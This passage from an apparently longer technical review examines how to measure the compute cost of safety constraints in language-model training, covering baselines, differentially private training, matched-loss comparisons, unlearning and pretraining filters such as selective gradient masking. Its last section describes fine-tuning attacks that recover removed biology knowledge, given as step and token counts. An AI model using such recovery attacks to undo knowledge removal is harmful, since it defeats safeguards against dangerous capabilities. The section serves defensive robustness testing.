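- **Slower use of hardware.** Chips are fastest at large, regular multiplications. A constraint that breaks these up, or moves more data between chips, takes longer even if the amount of arithmetic stays the same.

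FLOPs measure the extra arithmetic a constraint adds but not the time lost when chips run more slowly, so FLOPs and wall-clock time can rank two constraints in opposite orders. Suppose constraint A adds 20% to the arithmetic and runs at normal speed, while constraint B adds 5% but the chips do only 70% as much arithmetic per second. B uses fewer FLOPs than A, but it takes 1.5 times as long as the baseline, while A takes 1.2 times as long.

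Wall-clock time depends on the machine and on what else it is running. To correct for this, Kaddour and colleagues measured the average time per step on one reference computer and multiplied it by the number of steps, wherever the training took place. The result is in hours but doesn't vary with the hardware used for training. However, it only shows how a constraint would perform on the reference computer, and one that runs slowly there could run well on another kind of chip or with better code.

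Using this clock, they trained two older language models, BERT and T5, with six methods for faster training and with an ordinary baseline. Each run had a budget of 6, 12 or 24 hours on a single chip, and its learning rate finished falling when the budget ended. With 24 hours, none of the methods beat the baseline on practical tasks. One method, layer stacking, begins with a shallow network and deepens it by copying its layers, so the early steps take less compute. On a T5 instruction-following test, layer stacking scored 38.9 and the baseline 34.2 with a 6-hour budget, but with a 24-hour budget layer stacking scored 38.9 and the baseline 39.5.

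Three of the methods took longer per step than the baseline: selective backprop, a related way of choosing examples called RHO loss, and an optimizer called Sophia. On some tasks they were significantly worse than the baseline at every budget. When Kaddour and colleagues ignored the extra time per step, the baseline still matched the three methods. A comparison at matched steps would therefore have missed the harm that appeared at matched training time.

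### Baselines that nobody tuned

Even when compute is counted honestly, a comparison can mislead if the baseline is poorly tuned. The clearest evidence comes from pretraining optimizers. Over several years, researchers proposed many replacements for AdamW, the standard optimizer, and claimed that most of them were about twice as fast. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) retested ten of them against a carefully tuned AdamW on models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters.

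*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that a widely copied AdamW setup, taken from the GPT-3 recipe, used a poor learning rate for small models. Changing only the learning rate made AdamW up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model, a gain as large as most of the speedups claimed for newer optimizers.

To tune the optimizers fairly, the study changed one setting at a time, kept any change that lowered the loss by more than 0.003 nats, and repeated this until no change did. It then fitted AdamW's loss against the amount of training data to calculate how much data AdamW needed to match each of the other optimizers.

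| Optimizer | Claimed speed-up | Re-measured, 130 to 520 million parameters | Re-measured, 1.2 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2× | About 1.3×, at most 1.4× | About 1.1× |
| Soap | 1.4× | About 1.3×, at most 1.4× | About 1.1× |
| Mars | 2× | Under 1.2× (average for its type) | Not reported |
| Sophia | 2× | No significant gain | Not reported |

Soap's original claim was the closest to the new measurement, and its developers were among the few who had tuned the baseline separately. Sophia's developers had also tuned the baseline's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which greatly lowered AdamW's best learning rate.

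Even the remaining 1.1× speedup may be an overestimate, because Wen and colleagues counted tokens, and Muon and Soap can add up to 10% to the compute of each step, which would cancel the gain. The 1.2-billion-parameter models also showed no gain on practical tests, where AdamW averaged 67.2 and Muon 67.0 after the longest runs. A fitted curve suggested that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters, though that is far beyond the measured sizes.

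Giving both methods identical settings doesn't make the comparison fair, because their best settings can differ. Wen and colleagues found that the best weight decay (a steady pull of the weights towards zero) was about 0.6 for the Lion optimizer and 0.1 for AdamW, so using either value for both would handicap one of them. Doubling the learning rate of another optimizer, Soap, from its best value removed most of its lead over a fourth, Mars. Loss curves also crossed late in training, as the learning rate fell, so they recommend comparing only finished runs.

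Careful teams can still rank optimizers differently. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tested many of the same methods in models of up to 720 million parameters, and ranked Mars above Muon. Wen and colleagues think the main reason for the disagreement is batch size. They used batches of at least 400,000 tokens, which suit many chips, while the other team did its most thorough tuning with batches of at most 100,000, which suit a few. If they are right, which ranking applies depends on how many chips are used.

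Whether a comparison understates or overstates the slowdown from a safety constraint depends on which run was tuned better. Researchers who spend months improving a constraint and take the baseline's settings from an old paper will understate the slowdown. If their AdamW baseline needs twice the compute it should, a constraint that doubles the compute needed by a well-tuned baseline would appear to cause no slowdown. Researchers who copy a well-tuned baseline's settings into the constrained run will overstate the slowdown. This error is probably common in matched-steps experiments, which are meant to keep every setting the same.

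### Differentially private training

Training with differential privacy shows how much these choices can matter. The aim is to stop a model from revealing any one person's data. A training method is differentially private if adding or removing one person's text barely changes the probability of any outcome. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one person, and any set of possible models O,

Pr[training on D gives a model in O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[training on D′ gives a model in O] + δ

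A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. With ε = 2, one person's text can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 7.4, apart from that allowance.

The training program computes a separate gradient (the direction in which to change the weights) for each example. It clips any gradient longer than a fixed limit so that no example can have a large effect, then averages the clipped gradients and adds random noise to hide any influence a single example still has. Clipping and noise both slow learning. Larger batches help because the noise is then small compared with the part of the gradient that the examples share.

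McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, measured the slowdown with BERT models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters and 18 levels of noise. One of their comparisons used settings suited to ordinary training. For data from 10 million people and 10¹⁹ FLOPs, ordinary scaling laws would suggest something like BERT-Large, with 335 million parameters, trained for 7,500 steps in batches of about 1,300 examples. With private training, that setup performed very badly at most privacy levels. A private model with well-chosen settings needed less than a hundredth of the compute to do as well. If a matched-steps test only switched on the noise, the gap it measured would therefore be mostly due to a bad choice of model and batch size, not to privacy itself.

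With 10²² FLOPs, the best private model has about 100 million parameters, while the best ordinary model has about 10 billion. At common privacy levels, the private model needs 1,000 to 100,000 training tokens per parameter instead of about 20. A fair comparison at matched compute uses the best model of each kind for that budget, even though their sizes differ.

Past a certain point, more compute hardly helps the private model. With ε = 1 and data from 10 million people, progress stops at roughly 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs and a loss of 3.73. (BERT fills in missing words, so its losses aren't comparable with those of models that predict the next token.) Data from 100 million people would lower the loss to 2.26, given about 5 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Weakening the privacy to ε = 4 with the original 10 million people would lower it to 2.81. A developer in this position is limited by the amount of data or the privacy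 budget. A compute penalty would be misleading because no amount of compute closes the gap, so it is more useful to compare the models on a fixed dataset.

McKenna and colleagues estimated compute with the usual formula of six FLOPs per parameter per token, which leaves out clipping and noise. They justify the omission on the grounds that both are simple operations that require far less computation than the main multiplications. But they also warn that the code needs careful optimization to keep the overhead low, and the documentation for Google's *vaultgemma 1b* mentions the "significant computational overhead" of private training. Measuring compute in chip-hours would capture the overhead that the FLOP formula omits.

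VaultGemma is the model that Google built with these scaling laws. It has 1 billion parameters and a guarantee of ε ≤ 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The technical report, *VaultGemma* (2025), compares it with Gemma 3 1B, which it calls the non-private counterpart, and with the largest version of GPT-2, from 2019. These are the tests with scores for all three, in per cent:

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
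|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 26.5 | 38.3 | 39.8 |
| ARC-Easy (easier science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 68.0 | 77.4 | 70.5 |
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 62.0 | 68.8 | 61.8 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The comparison with Gemma 3 matches little besides the number of parameters. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences per step, or roughly 53 trillion tokens, which is about four passes through its 13-trillion-token dataset. Gemma 3 1B trained on 2 trillion tokens, according to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025). The private model therefore used around 27 times as much compute by the usual formula and still scored lower on every test. An ordinary model given that much compute would probably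 have done better than Gemma 3 1B, so in this respect the table understates how much privacy lowers scores. But Gemma 3 also learned from the outputs of a larger model (distillation) and used a newer mix of data, so some of its lead is unrelated to privacy. The table shows how VaultGemma compares with an available model of its size, but not how much privacy lowers scores at equal compute.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha and McKenna, 2025) compares its model with GPT-2 and concludes that private training now matches non-private models from "roughly 5 years ago". This comparison matches models on capability and expresses the gap in years. It is easy to understand and gives a developer a rough idea of how dated a private model would seem to users. But it is a poor measure of the constraint's effect, because VaultGemma had newer methods and far more data than GPT-2, and the privacy constraint offset those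 advantages. The match is also loose, since GPT-2 is well ahead on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, while VaultGemma is ahead on TriviaQA. GPT-2 even scores higher than Gemma 3 on ARC-Challenge, which is odd for such an old model and may mean that the tests were run differently.

To test for memorization, Google prompted VaultGemma with 50-token openings from about a million training samples. The model never reproduced the original continuation, even approximately, while all the non-private Gemma models showed some detectable memorization. But VaultGemma is also weaker than those models, so this test alone doesn't rule out that it memorized less because it learned less overall. An equally weak non-private model would have been a useful control. The mathematical privacy guarantee doesn't depend on a baseline, but it covers only single sequences, and the training mixture could include the same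 document up to seven times. Sinha and McKenna note that the model can still learn a fact that appears in many sequences.

There is direct evidence that private training does more than slow a model down. For *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) had several models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5% of the claims made by the privately trained VaultGemma were correct, compared with 50.3% for Gemma 2 2B, a larger model trained on the same mixture of data. GPT-2 scored 39.1%, even though it was released before any of the Wikipedia articles existed, while VaultGemma had probably trained on them.

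Ramesh and colleagues also taught GPT-2 invented facts, such as the capitals of fictional countries, repeating each one 1 to 60 times per pass through the data. Without noise, the model learned facts that appeared once per pass. At ε = 30 it needed 60 repetitions, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts. An early checkpoint of an ordinary model is therefore an imperfect substitute for a private model, even at the same average loss, because the ordinary model can learn rare facts that the private one may never learn.

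## Comparing at matched loss or matched capability

The experiments with private training show that two models with equal loss can still differ. But if a constrained model is safer than a baseline with the same loss, a gap in average prediction error on the test text can't explain the difference. Anything else that differs between the models still could, including whatever the researcher did to make their losses equal.

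### Three ways to reach equal loss

The constrained model usually finishes with a higher loss than the baseline. To close the gap, a researcher can stop the baseline early, use a smaller one, or train the constrained model for longer.

A baseline that stops early has trained on less text. Suppose a harmful passage appears once, at a random point in the training data. If the baseline stops at 80% of the run, it has a one-in-five chance of never training on the passage, while the constrained model trained on the whole dataset. A test of memorization could then make the constraint look harmful only because the baseline missed the passage. If the researcher uses a saved checkpoint instead of a finished shorter run, the learning rate also differs.

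A smaller baseline can train on the same text in the same order, but it has fewer weights to store facts in. It also uses less compute per answer, which may matter for reasoning. Small models are also harder to tune. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, tried random training settings on models of several sizes. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. If a researcher tunes a small baseline badly, its loss will be too high, and they will choose too large a baseline to match the constrained model.

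Training the constrained model for longer, until it matches the baseline, allows the baseline to stay in the form a developer would release. But the constrained model then uses more compute and trains on more text, or on the same text more often. The extra training can also teach it some of what the constraint should keep out, for instance from harmful passages that a filter missed. If the constraint raises the lowest loss the model can reach, it may never match the baseline.

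It helps to match the constrained model with two baselines, one that is stopped early and so trained on less text, and one that has fewer weights. If the constrained model is safer than both, neither the difference in text nor the difference in size is likely to explain the result alone.

### Choosing the text

Two models with equal loss on one set of texts can differ on another. For a constraint on knowledge, the natural choice is to match retain loss, the loss on material the model should know, and then compare forget loss, the loss on material it should not. Matching on a mixture of the two makes the baseline too weak. If 2% of the test text covers the forbidden subject and the constrained model's loss there is 1 nat higher, its overall loss is 0.02 higher even if its loss on the other text is unchanged. A researcher matching that overall loss has to pick a baseline that is slightly worse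 at everything. On the invented loss curve from earlier (1.8 + 1.2·x^(−0.15)), this baseline would have about 10% less compute than the constrained model.

The choice of test set matters for general text too. *Breaking the Token Ceiling* (2026) compares models that read tokens with models that read single bytes. Their loss curves crossed quickly on one test set and had not yet crossed on another, so the two sets favoured different models. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a technical report from Yandex, ranks the company's experimental models by loss and by average benchmark score. Agreement between the rankings was only 42% with loss measured on held-out training documents, compared with 87% on selected web pages, 93% on benchmark data and 94% on selected code. Some of that improvement comes from the selection, since Yandex chose the code for its agreement with programming benchmarks.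 But the 42% is worrying, because held-out training text is the conventional choice.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Two models can have the same average loss but different losses on individual tokens. Suppose one model gives every correct token a probability of 37%, a loss of 1 nat. The other gives half of the correct tokens a probability of 100% (a loss of 0) and the rest 13.5% (a loss of 2). Both average 1 nat, but the first is much more likely to get a hard token right. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) suggests that such differences could reflect different abilities.

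Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) showed early on, in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, that models with nearly the same loss can differ in capability. They trained models to fill in missing words in artificial text, for which they could calculate the lowest possible loss, then tested how useful the models' internal representations were for other tasks. At almost the same loss, larger models did better than smaller ones, by 2.0% to 6.9% depending on the dataset. Accuracy also kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.

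In another experiment, Liu and colleagues added a training objective designed to damage performance on later tasks without raising the loss. On one task, an ordinary model with a loss of 3.204 scored 89.9%, while the model trained with the added objective scored 83.1% with a loss of 3.206. This is the closest of their experiments to a safety constraint on the objective, and it shows that an added objective can reduce ability while barely changing the loss.

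Unlike large language models, these models were close to the lowest possible loss. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found a much tighter link between loss and performance far from that limit. They trained more than 30 models with 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese, and tested them on 12 benchmarks. Models with equal loss scored about the same, regardless of their size or how much text they had trained on. On four of the harder benchmarks, including MMLU (exam questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems), every model performed at chance level until its loss fell to about 2.2, so equal scores on these benchmarks above that loss are not evidence of equal ability.

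Du and colleagues kept the architecture, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and the training data fixed. They warn that the losses of models trained on different corpora aren't directly comparable, and suggest testing the models on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size.

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, compared more than 6,000 checkpoints, including Llama models, which are Transformers, and Mamba models, which use a quite different architecture. For models trained on the same data, nearly the same curve related loss on general text to loss on the correct answers to benchmark questions. Architecture made little difference to the curve, and size and optimizer settings made even less, but changing the training data shifted it substantially. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) found a single curve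 even across several ways of stretching a limited dataset, at least for averages over tasks. Lourie and colleagues call this regularity the perplexity-capability correspondence and rely on it to draw conclusions from small models. On this evidence, a filter on training data is the constraint most likely to change the relationship between loss and ability.

The link between loss and capability is also weaker for multi-step reasoning. In *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025) varied the number of experts, the sub-networks that a mixture-of-experts model chooses from for each token. As they added experts, the loss fell and scores on trivia and everyday situations improved. On GSM8K, a maths benchmark, adding experts beyond a certain number could make scores worse even as the loss kept falling. At equal loss, models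 that used more compute per token were better at maths, and neither reinforcement learning nor extra inference compute removed the difference.

*Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025) likewise found that performance on most tasks followed loss, but that models using a smaller share of their experts did worse on some tasks at the same loss, although writing out the reasoning helped these models more than it helped dense ones in its experiments. These models are sparse in their choice of experts rather than in their weights, but the result is still a reason for caution about matching weight-sparse and dense models on loss alone, as Gao and colleagues did.

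A change of optimizer can have a similar effect. *Nexus* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adjusts training to favour updates that help several kinds of text at once. A 3-billion-parameter model trained this way finished with nearly the same loss as an ordinary one (1.602 against 1.606), but scored 59% on GSM8K against the ordinary model's 44%. It scored lower on GPQA's graduate science questions (29.6% against 32.8%), although that may be chance, since its loss on the correct answers improved. Its average over all benchmarks was 3.2 points higher. The Muon optimizer raised the average by only 2.3 points, even though it reduced loss much more, by 0.029. On a separate set of texts, the adjusted model's loss was 0.012 lower than the ordinary model's, so a better choice of test text would have revealed some of the difference.

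Fine-tuning can also undo a match. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports cases in which the model with the lower pretraining loss did worse after fine-tuning. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data on predicting task scores from loss and found that simple linear laws fitted closely in only 39% of cases. Equal loss is decent evidence that two models trained on the same data have equal average ability, but it is weak evidence about any single skill, especially maths.

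### A cost that changes sign

In an invented example, a developer filters out text about computer hacking, and the filter also discards a lot of ordinary code. The developer replaces the discarded text with prose, so the constrained run and the baseline both last 10,000 steps and use the same compute. A researcher then finds the point where the baseline matches the constrained model, training the baseline for longer if necessary.

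| What the comparison holds equal | Constrained model's result | Baseline reaches it at | Compute penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on prose | 2.88 | Step 11,000 | −10% |
| Score on a reading test | 62% | Step 10,500 | −5% |
| Score on a programming test | 40% | Step 8,000 | 20% |

The filter made training more efficient when measured by loss on prose, but wasted a fifth of the compute when measured by programming performance. Both results are correct, and a benchmark with a suitable mix of reading and programming questions could show no penalty.

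### Matching on test scores

Models with similar average scores across a broad set of tests can differ on individual ones. Yandex trained two models that differed only in settings such as the learning rate. Their average scores on the benchmarks in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* were 68.6% and 69.1%, which most researchers would accept as a match. But the second scored 4.6 points higher on a Russian maths test and 4.1 points lower on the English version of MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. If a safety test involves finding security flaws in code, matching models on programming is better than matching them on a general average.

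Test scores are also noisier than loss. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that in models with 150 million parameters, a difference of 0.05 in loss corresponds to only 1 or 2 points of average accuracy. On the invented loss curve, a loss 0.05 above the baseline's at equal compute is a 24% penalty. A test with 1,000 questions can't reliably detect a difference of 1 or 2 points. If two models each get about half the questions right, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, or somewhat less when both answer the same questions.

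Noise can also bias the match. Scores on single tasks vary a lot between checkpoints, particularly in small models, as *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) notes. If a researcher picks the first baseline checkpoint that reaches the constrained model's score, that checkpoint was probably lucky and would do worse on new questions. The baseline then seems to need less compute than it does, so the penalty looks too large. To avoid this, the researcher can choose the checkpoint using half of the questions and check the match on the other half. Averages over many tasks are less noisy, and so is the probability a model gives to the correct answer.

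A score also depends on how well the tester brings out the model's ability, which researchers call elicitation. Yandex's developers found that longer worked examples in the prompt generally raised scores on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, but the effect varied by model. Without any examples, two of the outside models they tested could still solve hard problems given many attempts, while two others did much worse. A safety constraint might similarly affect how a model responds to prompts. If the researcher uses prompts developed on the baseline, the constrained model may look less capable than it is, and the researcher would then match it with a baseline that is too weak.

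One remedy is to search for good prompts separately for each model. Another is to fine-tune both models on the same examples before testing, as Yandex's developers did for tasks that involve using software tools. The amount of reasoning also matters, since a smaller model that reasons for longer can match a larger one's score.

### How far safety scores follow capability

Whether matching on capability changes a verdict about safety depends on the safety test. *Safetywashing* offers a way to check this by correlating safety scores with capability. It computes a capability score for each of 26 chat models, using the weighted combination of twelve general benchmark scores that varies most across the models. This combination accounts for 71% of the variation. The study then computes the rank correlation between the capability score and each safety score, reversing scales where necessary so that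 higher always means safer.

| Safety test | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral norms | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Gives good answers in conversation | 79% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Shows little social stereotyping | 29% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −31% |
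| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −67% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −88% |

*Safetywashing* concludes that around half of the safety benchmarks it examined are closely tied to capability. When a constraint slows training, the model's having learned less therefore makes the constraint look worse on the tests at the top of the table, such as ETHICS, and better on those at the bottom, such as WMDP. With only 26 models, correlations of around 30% in either direction are hard to distinguish from zero. The correlations also come from finished models by different developers, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when one model learns less.

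*Safetywashing* argues that rules about fair comparison are unlikely to solve the problem. Early work on robustness to corrupted inputs controlled for capability, but later work moved away from doing so. The paper instead recommends tests with the control built in. For example, a measure of misjudged confidence alone has a 20.1% correlation with accuracy in language models, compared with 95.5% for the Brier score, which also penalizes wrong answers. This approach suits calibration, but tests of dangerous knowledge can't be separated from capability as neatly because they measure knowledge itself, so they still need a matched baseline.

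### Unlearning methods at equal retention

Unlearning methods try to remove knowledge from a finished model, and a method can easily do this by ruining the model. To compare methods fairly, Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Evaluations and Comparisons for LLM Unlearning Methods*, first bring them to roughly equal retention, meaning performance on the material the model should keep. They do this by mixing the weights from before and after unlearning:

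mixed weights = (1 − α) · original weights + α · unlearned weights

They choose the largest α that still preserves a set share of the original retention, then measure how much of the unwanted material remains. They measure both with extraction strength, which is high when a model needs only a short opening to complete a text word for word.

The simplest method they tested, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly. Before the mixing step, it brought extraction strength close to zero for the unwanted material, but also for everything else, so the model was useless. A gentler method called negative preference optimization (NPO) kept more of both. These are the results after mixing for Llama-2-7B, when the methods had to remove 5% of a set of invented facts:

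| Method | Extraction strength, material to keep | Extraction strength, material to remove |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.78 | 0.70 |
| Gradient ascent plus normal training on material to keep | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| NPO | 0.72 | 0.11 |
| Gradient ascent plus a penalty for changed predictions on material to keep | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Gradient ascent was the worst of the six methods in this test, although it had seemed excellent at removal. Two variants of it that also protect the material to keep did much better, and one of them slightly beat NPO. The match is loose, since gradient ascent kept a little more than the others. The order also isn't stable. When the methods had to remove only 1% of the facts, gradient ascent left 0.13 and NPO left 0.25.

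Mixing weights has a practical advantage over weakening the baseline because it needs no new training run and leaves the model's size unchanged. But it only works when one model started from the other's weights. Weights from two models trained separately from scratch don't generally line up, so mixing them would probably produce a useless model. The ranking may depend on how much of the original performance the researcher requires a model to retain, so *GRU* (2025) repeats the comparison for its own method at 85%, 90% and 95%.

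### Matching on an effect of the constraint

All of these matches face a general statistical objection. The constraint changes loss and capability, and matching on something a treatment changes can remove part of the treatment's effect from the comparison.

Suppose an ordinary model completes 60 of 100 harmful tasks, a constrained model completes 45, and a baseline stopped early at the constrained model's loss completes 52. The constraint prevents 15 tasks when compared at matched steps, but only 7 at matched loss. The remaining reduction of 8 comes with a general loss of ability, but the constrained model still can't do those tasks, so reporting only the 7 understates the reduction in harm. Some constraints are also meant to work by reducing ability. If a filter removes virology and the researcher matches loss on text that includes biology, part of the reduction of 8 is the intended effect.

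Matching can also select models that differ in other ways. Suppose a researcher collects published models, some trained with a constraint and some without, and compares those with equal benchmark scores. A model that reached the score despite a constraint probably had some other advantage, such as better data. If better data also makes models safer, the researcher will wrongly credit the constraint with that improvement. In a controlled experiment, the researcher at least knows how the models were matched, whether by training the constrained model for more steps or the baseline for fewer.

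Many questions are about models of a given ability. If a company needs a coding assistant and a constrained model can't do the job, the company will train it for longer or make it larger until it can. The company is then choosing between an ordinary model and a constrained model with extra training or size, so it needs a comparison at matched capability. That comparison measures the combined effect of the constraint and the extra training or size. This argument is weaker when the baseline is an ordinary model whose training was stopped early, because few companies would release one. An early-stopped baseline is still useful for finding out whether a constraint does more than weaken the model.

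Dyslexia researchers have had a similar debate. Dyslexic children do worse than others of their age on many tests of speech sounds, but this might be because they have read less, so some researchers compared them with younger children who read equally well. Peter Bryant and Usha Goswami argued in 1986 that each design gives a clear answer for only one kind of result. If dyslexic children do worse than younger children at the same reading level, their reading level can't be the reason. If they do equally well, the result is ambiguous, because being older may have helped them make up for a real weakness. With children of the same age, a difference is ambiguous, but the absence of one suggests that the skill isn't behind the reading problem. Matched loss is like equal reading level, and matched steps are like equal age. If a constrained model knows less dangerous chemistry than a baseline with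 equal retain loss, the constraint did more than slow general learning. If it knows just as much as the baseline at matched steps, the constraint has failed, since the model learned less overall but kept the same dangerous knowledge. The second inference doesn't apply to a test like ETHICS, where learning less lowers the safety score, so a constraint could bring a real improvement and still leave scores equal at matched steps.

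## Keeping dangerous knowledge out during pretraining

Developers who constrain a model's knowledge want it to learn the dangerous subject slowly and everything else at full speed, so a large compute penalty is desirable on that subject but not on other text. Researchers therefore measure loss separately on the subject they want to remove, on neighbouring subjects and on general text. Several methods limit what a model learns during pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict general text. They differ mainly in how precisely they target what the model shouldn't learn.

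### From discarding documents to masking gradients

Document filtering is the simplest method. A classifier scores every document in the training data, and the developer discards those above a threshold and trains on the rest. A lower threshold removes more dangerous text but also more harmless text.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens instead, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their classifier labels each token in context, because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They handle flagged tokens in one of two ways. With loss masking, the flagged tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. With token removal, a placeholder also replaces each flagged token in the input. Removal is more thorough but leaves gaps in the surrounding sentences.

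Filtering individual tokens wastes much less harmless text than filtering whole documents. Rathi and Radford's document classifier flagged 18% of documents as medical, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. A document filter also lets a good deal of medical text through, because about 77% of all documents contained at least one medical token.

Both kinds of filtering depend on accurate labels, because a model still learns from any dangerous passage that the classifier misses. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues proposed in 2024, is meant to handle such mistakes better. The model trains on the dangerous text, but what it learns there goes mostly into a reserved set of weights, which the developer deletes afterwards.

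Shilov and colleagues developed a version called selective gradient masking (SGTM). Their Wikipedia model has 16 layers, each with 32 attention heads (which combine information from different positions in the text) and 4,096 hidden units (which process each position separately). In every layer they reserved one head and 64 hidden units for biology. Training then works as follows:

1. On articles labelled as biology, the whole model makes the prediction. The training program computes every gradient as usual but sets the gradients for the general weights to zero, so only the reserved weights change.
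2. On a random 10% of the other articles, the program switches the reserved weights off while the model predicts, so the general weights learn to manage without them.
3. On the remaining 90%, training is ordinary and can change every weight.
4. After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Any biology the classifier missed is in the other articles, mostly in the 90% that get ordinary training. The reserved weights have already specialized in biology by then, so they take up most of what the model learns from the missed text, an effect researchers call absorption. In the bilingual experiment, Shilov and colleagues left 144 million Spanish tokens unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% as many. This is also a comparison at matched loss, but it measures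 the result in tokens of unwanted text instead of compute. This share fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters, which is encouraging, though these are tiny models.

### SGTM and filtering on Wikipedia

In the Wikipedia experiment, Shilov and colleagues compared SGTM with two document filters. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science, where unlabelled biology is most likely to appear. Every run had the same number of steps as the ordinary baseline. Compute was also roughly equal, because SGTM computes the same gradients as ordinary training before it discards some of them.

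Deleting weights can leave a model giving some biology words absurdly low probabilities, and the resulting loss would overstate how much knowledge had gone. The researchers therefore fitted a small correction to each model's output probabilities before measuring its loss. They then converted the final losses into compute penalties:

| Method | General subjects | Adjacent subjects | Biology |
|---|---|---|---|
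| SGTM | 5% | 38% | 99% |
| Weak filter | −10% | 7% | 95% |
| Strict filter | −15% | 67% | 96% |

General subjects are culture, geography and history, and adjacent subjects are the three that the strict filter removed. (Elsewhere in the paper, Shilov and colleagues give SGTM's general penalty as 6%.)

The filters have negative penalties on general subjects because the filtered runs were as long as the baseline run but contained no biology, so they included more training on everything else. The baseline would have needed 10% or 15% more compute to match them on general text. The extra training may not explain the whole difference, since removing 3.7% of the tokens leaves room for only about 4% more training on the rest. Some of the difference could come from capacity in a small model that biology no longer takes up, and some could be measurement error, which the conversion from loss to compute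 magnifies.

SGTM's 5% compute penalty is relative to a model with no protection. A developer who has already decided to remove biology is choosing between SGTM and a filter, and SGTM's penalty is larger relative to a filter. SGTM learned general subjects as well as the baseline would with 95% of the compute, while the weak filter did as well as the baseline would with 110%. SGTM's figure is therefore about 14% lower than the weak filter's and about 17% lower than the strict filter's.

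On adjacent subjects, SGTM did better than the strict filter but worse than the weak one. Even the weak filter hurt performance there, because knowing some biology helps a model predict medical text. The strict filter, which removed the adjacent subjects altogether, kept only 33% of the baseline's compute by this measure, against 62% for SGTM.

The biology penalties look almost identical as percentages, but they correspond to slowdowns of about 20 times for the weak filter, 25 for the strict filter and 100 for SGTM. The SGTM number is rough, because a penalty that rounds to 99% could mean a slowdown of anywhere from 67 to 200 times. It also relies on extrapolating the fitted curve, because a 99% penalty corresponds to 1% of the largest baseline's compute and the smallest baseline used about 1.8%.

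All of these penalties were measured on finished models. Shilov and colleagues also plotted biology loss against retain loss throughout each run to compare the methods at equal retain loss. SGTM removes the most biology knowledge in this comparison. Its biology loss is higher than either filter's at any given loss on general subjects, and also at any given loss on adjacent subjects, even though it ends training with the worst general loss of the three methods.

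A plot like this can hide a large difference in compute. The older form of gradient routing follows nearly the same curve as the weak filter, so the two methods look equally good at equal retain loss. But gradient routing took its whole training run to reach the point on that curve that the weak filter reached after about 20% of training, so it needed around five times the compute for the same result. The real factor is probably higher, because the weak filter's figure comes from an early checkpoint and not a finished run.

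Shilov and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the older method stopping the error signal partway through the network, which distorts the updates to weights further back. SGTM lets the signal through, then discards the unwanted updates.

### Fine-tuning attacks on matched checkpoints

A model with high loss on biology may still hold the knowledge in a form that a little more training would bring back. Shilov and colleagues therefore attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on equal parts biology and other text until their biology loss fell to the baseline's. They included a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a finished model's internal representations of unwanted material.

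| Model | Steps to recover | Biology tokens used |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million |

SGTM seems slightly more robust than the weak filter and as robust as the strict one. But the SGTM model also had the worst general loss of the three, and a weaker model might relearn anything more slowly, so the learned-less confound applies to this robustness test too.

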